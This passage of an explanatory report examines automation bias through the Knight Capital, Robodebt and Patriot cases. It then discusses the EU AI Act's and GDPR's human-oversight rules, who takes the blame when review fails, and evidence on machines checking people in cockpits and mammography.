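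The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. In late July, Knight added new code to the router for a service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg, so when orders meant for the new service reached that server, they switched the old function back on.

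Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a very large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. Their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts and did not show the limit for each account, so they had to remember the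 limits. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account combined positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The staff had 89 minutes to act on the e-mails before trading opened, which should have been enough to find the missing code. Once trading began, no person could have reacted in time to prevent a serious loss. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second.

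Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Such a control would have exposed the fault at once. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, so the idea was not new to the firm. The monitoring tool could protect the firm only if an employee recognised the danger and intervened, but the SEC doesn't say that Knight left out the automatic stop because employees were watching the screen.

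When Knight's employees did intervene, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to diagnose it while it kept trading. They did not understand the system's current state, a problem Bainbridge had warned of for operators who take over suddenly.

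The firm's reviews of its own controls had not found the weakness either. Months earlier, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's controls complied with the law. The chief executive did not notice that it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

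Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian programme that used tax records to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in 2023.

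The software looked for differences between the income people had reported to the benefits agency and the income in their tax records. The agency assessed benefits by the fortnight, while the tax records gave income over a longer period, often a year. Unless the agency received and accepted other evidence, it spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stopped work and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The agency then tells her to repay money she was entitled to. The error is largest for people with irregular earnings, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use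 of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, adds that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The agency had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result reflected their real income. The new scheme applied it automatically, according to a passage from the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Compliance officers had previously taken part in these reviews, but the agency now expected to conduct most of them entirely online and aimed to reduce its staff's involvement, or preferably eliminate it. The inquiry found this change critical to achieving the savings the agency had predicted.

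In most cases, therefore, the person who saw the system's output was the recipient accused of owing the debt. A lawyer quoted by LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, said the scheme effectively shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the agency to the recipient. Recipients had to check the output without the powers or resources of the agency's staff. Some had to account for income from as early as the 2010–11 financial year, at least four years before the scheme began. An old payslip could correct the average, but this didn't protect people who had lost their payslips or who assumed that the government must be right.

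APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept the scheme and its rule in place for almost three more years, until November 2019. The complaints had already revealed a problem that affected many cases, just as a reviewer's discovery of one faulty item should when many items share the same fault.

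The scheme lacked both human and legal safeguards. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the agency's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes wrote in her preface (in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) that there seemed to have been remarkably little interest in making sure the scheme was legal.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages around A$4,000 per person. The government later reduced the debts to zero, but this could not undo the distress. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

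Keeping the compliance officers would have helped only if they could check more than the calculation. An officer could have rung the employer, asked for fortnightly pay records and found that the student owed nothing. But officers would have approved every one of these debts if they had checked only whether the software had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly.

### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it misclassified friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues reconstruct the causes from later research and a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense.

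The Patriot missile system can label an object as friendly, unknown or hostile on its own, based on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic query that asks aircraft to identify themselves. In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threats and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator monitors the system instead of approving each shot.

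At least some of the 2003 incidents happened in semi-automatic mode. The system showed the operator an object it had misidentified, and the operator confirmed the attack. The system could not have fired without that confirmation, so these cases meet even the strict definition of a human in the loop.

The operators had little time to question the label. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and warned that crews would have very limited time to decide about ballistic missiles. A real missile may kill a crew that hesitates. Their training was mostly repeated drills, which critics said taught them to react rather than exercise judgement. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

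The missing safeguard was an operator who could tell when the label was wrong. More training might have helped, but operators also needed better information. An operator who distrusts a label needs other evidence about the aircraft before the time to fire runs out. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy did not suit the mission.

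In the naval case mentioned earlier, the problem was distrust of the automated system. The US Navy's AEGIS works much like Patriot, but the Navy trains its sailors to rely more on their own decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which carried AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They would have avoided the disaster if they had relied on the AEGIS data.

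### Which disasters automation bias caused

These four cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often missed errors lead to disaster. One way to judge whether a less trusting reviewer would have made a difference in them is to imagine that everyone involved had the same information, time, authority and rules but no automation bias.

| Case | How the error began | Why it continued | Would people free of automation bias have stopped it? |
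|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | A dose entered in the wrong unit | Staff dismissed alerts, and the nurse trusted the scanner | Probably, at the last step |
| Knight Capital | Old code on one server | Nothing stopped the router automatically | Probably not |
| Robodebt | An unlawful method of calculating income | Officials removed human checks and ignored criticism | No, unless they could reject the method |
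| Patriot | Wrong labels for friendly aircraft | Operators trusted the labels and had little time | Possibly |

Automation bias is the strongest candidate for the main cause of the Patriot shootings, at least where an operator confirmed the wrong target. The system misclassified the aircraft, and the operator, who was there to catch such faults, made a commission error by accepting the classification. Even so, the evidence does not show that an unbiased operator would have held fire. With a confusing display and a few moments to decide, a careful person might also have concluded that the aircraft was a threat. The Army's choices about training and operating modes made the bias more likely, so it would be a mistake to blame the bias on the crew alone.

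At UCSF, automation bias was one cause among several. The nurse rightly thought the dose was strange, but the scan reassured her. Otherwise, she would probably have asked someone. But the order should never have reached her. A software default helped create it, staff saw so many alerts that they had learned to ignore them, including the one that mattered, and no part of the system blocked a dose 39 times too large. Training the nurse to distrust scanners would not have fixed any of these problems.

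Knight's disaster was mainly a failure of software and the procedures around it. Nobody followed bad advice from a machine. Knight had never told its staff to treat the unread e-mails as warnings, and even a suspicious employee had no particular reason to open them, so this was not a clear case of an omission error. Once trading began, the losses grew too quickly for people to contain. An automatic limit would have worked regardless of how much the staff trusted the router.

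Robodebt's averaging rule was flawed and unlawful, and the software applied it as intended. Some officials may have trusted the results more because a computer produced them, but the inquiry mainly criticised the scheme's illegality, haste and lack of thought for the people affected. The agency had also removed most of the reviewers who could have shown automation bias in individual cases. If it had kept them and told them to apply the averaging rule, even a vigilant reviewer would still have sent the student a bill.

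## Laws that require a human reviewer, and who is blamed when review fails

The officials who ran Robodebt removed most of the employees who might have questioned a debt. A law can forbid that by requiring a person to take part in automated decisions. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have such requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The European Union's AI Act is more specific and names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

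### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and credit scoring (Annex III). The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table lists their main duties, based on the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages.

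| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Automation bias | Enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output | No explicit duty |
| Daily use | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
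| Stopping | Enable overseers to halt the system safely | Suspend use and report the problem if the system may present a risk |

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum workload or a share of errors the overseer must catch. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the necessary skills, attention or motivation. He overlooks Article 26, which covers skills, but he is right about attention and motivation.

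The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation may work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's experiment with pairs, but two people who see the same blurred image and the same suggested name may still make the same mistake.

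Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning the bias. They think a court could read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, because the training an overseer needs depends partly on the risks that Article 14 describes.

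A provider might also try to meet its duty by putting a warning in the manual. Skitka's results suggest that this would do little to reduce omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier reject such a minimal reading of the duty because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also see a risk that a provider could overcorrect by making its program present results as doubtful so that overseers reject more of them. Rejecting good results would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

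Some systems in sensitive areas fall outside Article 14 because their providers expect a person to review the output. A provider can classify such a system as not high-risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides this itself, and no authority checks the decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. A provider can therefore cite human review as a reason it need not guard against the reviewer's bias.

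### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. The EU cited delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the technical standards that providers need.

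Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and providers may keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. A recruitment program that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2035 without its provider ever having to help employers guard against automation bias. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

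The Omnibus also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that employees who worked with it had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### Decisions that rest solely on a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead gives rights to the people whom decisions affect. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists express consent, necessity for a contract and authorisation by law as the three exceptions. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must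 at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision with a click. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to meet their payment commitments, and banks used these scores when deciding on loans. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm to the applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

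The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the court's reasons, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's step counted as a decision.

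Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the case that an organisation could employ trained overseers who know about automation bias, meet all its duties under Articles 14 and 26, and still be making solely automated decisions if the machine's output effectively determines the result. This is a plausible extension of the ruling, but the court was dealing with a score that one company passed to another. If later courts accept the argument, a reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine will give an organisation little legal protection.

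Under the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The reports about Cigna suggest that this rule may not guarantee much of a review. Unless a regulator checks what the doctor read and for how long, an insurer can appear to comply by producing the doctor's signature.

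### How to prove that a reviewer was biased

Suppose a bank's overseer approves a wrongful refusal and the applicant blames automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision will rarely prove this, because careful people also make mistakes. An expert would usually need to examine many decisions, and even a long record may be ambiguous. If 1 per cent of a program's decisions are wrong, an overseer who catches every error will still approve the other 99 per cent. There is about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that 200 decisions contain no error, so 200 approvals without an objection do not show that the overseer stopped reading. For 1,000 decisions, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The calculation depends on the program's true error rate, which the parties may dispute.

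An expert could recreate the reviewer's working conditions and test people in them, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would usually cost too much. A standard psychological test for automation bias might be cheaper, but courts would have reason to be cautious about it, because psychologists still disagree about how well the best-known test of unconscious racial and other biases predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the parties to rely mainly on expert testimony about the reviewer's instructions, working conditions and timestamps. Timestamps can show that a reviewer approved a refusal in two seconds, but not whether the reviewer trusted the machine or had no time.

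The evidence may also be deleted before a dispute is resolved. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Nick van Terheyden did not get Cigna's refusal overturned until seven months after his test, so a similar dispute in the EU could last longer than the six-month minimum.

Sometimes the parties cannot agree on whether the machine was wrong, and then nobody can prove that the overseer accepted a wrong answer. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider promises that its hiring program will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program selects four men and three women. The rate for women is 75 per cent of the rate for men, so the program fails the provider's test of fairness. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may judge the selection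 fair after looking at the candidates. EU courts have relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds in discrimination cases.

These problems also make it hard for a regulator to test in advance whether oversight will work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They think testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies will impose that cost on every high-risk system.

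### Requiring oversight without evidence that it works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that governments require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it, and that these requirements make flawed systems seem legitimate. Suppose a welfare agency proposes to use a program that often wrongly accuses people of fraud, and responds to critics by promising that an employee will review every accusation. If the employee misses most of the errors, the program harms nearly as many people as it would without review, but the agency can still cite the review to defend the program.

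Experiments on automation bias support the claim that people are poor overseers, but they do not show that review is useless. A reviewer who catches half of the false accusations prevents much harm, as long as the agency keeps its other safeguards. It is also hard to know whether agencies would drop bad systems if they could not promise human review. Robodebt, for example, went ahead without a reviewer. Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight, which would make the agency, and not just one employee, responsible for whether the system should be in use.

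*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Green's count of more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. It says policymakers who add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker who notices that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well may wrongly conclude that the two together will handle everything well. Working with software changes how the person behaves, as when participants in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

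Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, but agree that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-machine system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation. They also want lawmakers to decide what the person in the system is meant to do, and identify nine kinds of role, only one of which is to correct the machine.

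Critics treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example", although it already mentioned automation bias. The current Act partly addresses their criticism by covering both the system's design and the reviewer's competence, but it still leaves the reviewer's workload largely to the deployer.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nurse who gave a boy 39 pills at UCSF would have been a moral crumple zone if the hospital had blamed only her, because she had not designed the ordering software or its many alerts. Microsoft's statement about "human error" in the Ottawa guide also shifted attention to an unnamed person.

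A reviewer may still deserve some blame if they could have acted differently with the time, information and authority they had. An editor with an hour to read a short article and the power to reject it deserves some blame for approving it unread. The case of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car, is harder to judge. She could have looked at the road, but people are bad at the kind of monitoring Uber assigned her.

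The risk of blame may make doctors more likely to follow a machine. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they must document and justify the decision, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. A doctor who is fairly confident that the lump is harmless may order the biopsy anyway. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on doctors to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to people who already lack time.

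The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a breach of Article 14 could lead to a substantial fine. An employer can still discipline a reviewer, and a patient may be able to sue a doctor.

Hallsworth suggests that people feel less responsible and become less motivated when they lose control over the outcome. If so, threatening reviewers with blame may not make them more careful unless they have the power to change the result. He also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, which linked high AI oversight to 12 per cent more mental fatigue. This is a reason to consider the strain of the job before punishing reviewers who fail at it, although the survey does not establish that oversight caused the fatigue.

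### Reasons for human review besides catching errors

People often defend human review for reasons other than accuracy, some of which do not depend on the reviewer's miss rate. Someone refused a loan may want to challenge the decision or have a person consider their circumstances. The public may want someone with the power to stop a harmful system and someone who can be held responsible for it.

The right to contest a decision can remain valuable even if routine review catches few errors. An appellant points to a specific decision and can supply new evidence, and wrong decisions are probably more common among appeals. In the earlier model of rare errors, if 1 per cent of refusals are wrong, a reviewer with d′ = 3 misses about 51 per cent of the wrong ones in routine work. If half of the appealed refusals are wrong, the same reviewer misses only about 7 per cent of the wrong ones, even without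 new evidence.

Appeals cannot replace routine review, however, because most people do not appeal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and 5 per cent of the claimants appeal, the share Cigna expected. The reviewer would correct about 47 of the 50 appealed refusals. The same reviewer would have caught 487 of the 1,000 in routine review. The person who hears the appeal must also be willing to reconsider, and may need to come from outside the company, as in van Terheyden's case.

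Whether a review respects a person's dignity depends more on the reviewer's attention than on accuracy. An official who listens to a claimant and reads the file treats that person with respect, even if the decision is wrong. It is disrespectful for a doctor to approve a batch of refusals without opening the files, even if every refusal is correct. Review can still protect dignity when reviewers miss a high proportion of errors because the errors are rare or hard to recognise, but not when reviewers have only seconds for each person.

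A reviewer who misses most errors can also be useful by stopping the system, since they may need to catch only one instance of a fault that affects thousands of decisions. The reviewer then needs the authority to halt the whole process, because overruling a single decision leaves the fault in place. Article 14 requires providers to make both overruling and halting possible, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority. Robodebt shows why this authority matters, since the scheme continued for years despite public criticism.

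Human review can also make the public more willing to accept a system. It may do so even when the reviewer catches almost no errors, as long as the public does not know how many are missed. This is Green's concern about legitimacy. Public confidence is therefore a poor reason to keep a reviewer unless the organisation can show that the review achieves something else.

Accountability is the strongest argument for keeping people involved, because nobody can discipline a program or expect it to answer to the person it harmed. But a reviewer who had two seconds for each decision cannot honestly vouch for any of them. A company can be accountable for an automated system without having someone sign off on every item. Its managers can answer for choosing the system, the number of cases and the size of the review team, and a regulator can fine the company. Knight Capital, for example, paid a penalty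 although no employee had approved its trades one by one.

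## The case for machines that check people

The laws in the previous section are written for systems in which a machine does the work and a person checks it. An organisation can instead have a person do the work and a machine check it. The machine then watches for rare errors, a job that people do badly, and the person stays in practice at the task. Airlines and hospitals have used such arrangements for decades, with mixed results.

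### Who flies and who monitors

Wiener and Curry (1980) set out the idea for airline cockpits in *Flight-Deck Automation*. A warning system is a form of automation because it does monitoring that a pilot would otherwise do, though Wiener and Curry noted that people usually take "cockpit automation" to mean autopilots and other equipment that controls the aircraft's path. An airline can automate control without automating monitoring, or the reverse. Wiener and Curry drew this as a square, with control running from manual to automatic along one side and monitoring along the other.

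| Who flies | Who monitors | Example | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Pilot | Flying by hand without warning systems | High workload, fatigue |
| Computer | Pilot | Automatic landing while the crew watches | Missed failures, fading skills |
| Pilot | Computer | Flying by hand with a ground proximity warning | False alarms, ignored alarms, reliance on the alarm |
| Computer | Computer | Automatic flight with automatic warnings | Boredom, complacency, loss of competence |

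The paper's figure lists high workload and fatigue as one set of drawbacks, and boredom, complacency and erosion of competence as another. In the table, these appear in the corners they fit best, and the other drawbacks come from problems discussed elsewhere in the paper. Real cockpits fall between the corners, since an airline can automate part of either task.

Wiener and Curry did not recommend the same division of work between people and machines for every task. They left open whether a person detects failures better while controlling a system or while only monitoring it. In a later paper, Wiener argued that designers should reconsider the traditional advice to use people as monitors of machines, and should give people a more active role, with computers to support their decisions.

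### Why the reversed roles might work

The argument for having machines check people rests on three premises:

1. People who do a task themselves stay informed about it and keep the skill to do it.
2. A machine does not tire of watching for events that seldom happen.
3. When the machine disagrees with the person, the person looks again and can tell who is right.

Some evidence supports the claim that doing a task keeps people informed. In the simulator study mentioned earlier, people driving reacted to a hazard about 1.5 seconds sooner than people supervising an automated car. Wiener and Curry quote a training manager at an airline where co-pilots moved from the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. He said that even above-average co-pilots had become inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the L-1011, and the airline doubled part of their training. This is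 one manager's impression, but it fits Bainbridge's account of fading skill.

Doing the work also narrows a person's attention. Wiener and Curry observed that pilots tend to handle unusual tasks one at a time. For example, a pilot concentrating on a difficult turn may stop watching the airspeed. A machine that monitors the airspeed is useful even if the pilot is skilled and alert.

Machines don't tire, but this helps only with problems their designers anticipated. A program can compare the airspeed with a limit as reliably on the thousandth flight as on the first, but it won't detect a danger it has no way to measure. Wiener and Curry thought people were clearly better than any automatic monitor at noticing that a colleague was incapacitated or behaving strangely.

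The premise about a second look holds only when there is time for one. A radiologist who receives a mistaken warning can spend another minute on the scan, but a pilot may not have that time. In 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver when its control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they had only a split second to choose, and they abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and some passengers were injured. Wiener and Curry think the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

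The case for machines that check people does not automatically extend to machines that correct people without asking. In 1979 a propeller aircraft took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to stop the crew from shutting down the wrong engine after a loss of power. A broken hose caused the device to disable the right-hand propeller, although that engine was working. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific. An automatic stop may still be the best option when there is no time to ask, as at Knight Capital, but its designers have to consider what happens when it acts by mistake.

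If these premises hold, having machines check people is also safer than human review when the check fails. If an automatic checker breaks down, a person has still done the work with care, unless they have come to rely on the checker. Under human review, nobody examines the machine's output once the reviewer stops paying attention.

### Doctorow's two offers to a hospital

Cory Doctorow makes the same case for radiology in *AI companies will fail*, an essay in The Guardian from January 2026. He imagines a hospital whose radiologists each read about 100 X-rays a day. The hospital buys an AI tool that gives an instant second opinion, and asks its radiologists to look again whenever the tool suggests they have missed a tumour. The hospital accepts that they may then read only 98 X-rays a day. Doctorow says he would be delighted with this arrangement.

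He does not expect hospitals to get that offer, because investors have not put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI to make radiology more expensive. He imagines a salesman telling a hospital group to dismiss nine out of ten radiologists. The group would save $20 million a year and pay half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would oversee the AI's diagnoses and take the blame when the AI missed a tumour.

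A buyer might prefer the salesman's offer because it saves $10 million. To read as many X-rays as before at 98 a day each, the group would instead need about 2 per cent more radiologists. If nine-tenths of the current radiologists cost $20 million, all of them cost about $22 million, so the additional ones would cost roughly $450,000 a year, plus the price of the software. But under the salesman's offer, each remaining radiologist would be responsible for 1,000 X-rays a day, with about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day instead of nearly five minutes. In the earlier illustration of a fixed review team, the same change raised the miss rate from 11 to 66 per cent.

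Doctorow calls a person who gets help from a machine a "centaur" and a person who serves as an appendage to one a "reverse centaur". Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) gives his example of a reverse centaur, an Amazon delivery driver surrounded by AI cameras that monitor their driving. The driver does the work and a machine checks it, as is also true of the radiologist who gets a second opinion. The important difference is who controls the response to a warning. Doctorow's radiologist receives the warning and looks again, but monitoring can also be used to report a worker to a manager. Wiener and Curry raised this issue when they asked whether an operator should get an early alert and a chance to correct the problem before anyone else hears the alarm.

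Hospitals have so far not accepted the salesman's offer. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Yet the number of radiologists is growing steadily, and forecasters expect it to rise by at least 26 per cent over the next three decades. This shows that hospitals can buy a great deal of AI without dismissing most of their radiologists, though it does not refute Doctorow, whose claim is about what investors hope to sell.

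### Warnings in the cockpit and on the ward

A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots when they are descending dangerously towards the ground. Congress made these systems mandatory in the United States in 1974. In 1980, Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft that struck terrain, in the United States and worldwide. They gave no figures and acknowledged that nobody could know how many lives the system had saved. Comparing accidents before and after 1974 also can't separate its effect from other improvements in air safety. But terrain strikes are the accidents one would expect the system to prevent, and it acts as a check on people by interrupting a crew that does not know it is in danger.

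Pilots often strongly criticized the system for its false alarms, but a crew can also ignore a correct warning. In 1978 a jet approached Rochester, New York, much too fast. The warning sounded three times, and the airline's procedures required the crew to respond, but the captain continued the approach and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed. The jet landed about halfway along the runway and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person.

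A crew may also miss an alert entirely. In December 1972, before ground proximity warnings became mandatory, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying on autopilot near Miami while its crew tried to fix a landing gear indicator light. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. An altitude alert chimed loudly enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick it up, but the crew did not notice it and flew into the ground. Adding more alerts does not necessarily solve this problem. Designers often responded to a serious accident by adding a warning for its cause, and the Boeing 747 ended up with 455 warnings and cautions, compared with 188 on the older 707.

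Hospitals use barcode scanners in a similar way. When a nurse scans a medicine, software compares it with the patient's order and can warn the nurse if it is the wrong drug before the patient takes it. The comparison is simple, and a computer can make it equally well at any hour of a long shift.

But a scanner can't catch a mistake in the order itself, like the one that caused the overdose at UCSF. The crew's mistake is less likely to affect a ground proximity warning, because the warning responds to the aircraft's actual movement and not to the crew's plan. One overdose can't show whether scanners do more good than harm, because a wrong pill stopped by a scanner attracts no attention. A fair test would compare the rate of medication errors on similar wards with and without scanners.

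### Why the first mammography software disappointed

Breast screening provides much better evidence, because clinics examine very large numbers of women and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. The first widely used software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that US regulators approved CAD in 1998, that the public health insurer Medicare paid for it by 2002, and that clinics used it for 74 per cent of mammograms in 2008. American clinics were willing to buy a second opinion that made screening more expensive, at least when insurers paid for it, which is an exception to Doctorow's view of what buyers want.

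Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years. At these seven, radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but the clinics had fewer than 160 cancers after the change, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and the number of biopsies per mammogram rose by about a fifth. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for every additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD, clinics recalled 156 women unnecessarily and performed 14 unnecessary biopsies.

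In a larger study, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, overall or in any subgroup of women. Radiologists who used CAD found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancers, according to The ASCO Post. MDedge reports that sensitivity was lower with CAD in one subgroup of radiologists.

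Neither study assigned clinics to CAD at random, so differences between clinics may have affected the results. But the 2015 study included 3,159 cancers, enough that a large benefit would probably have been visible.

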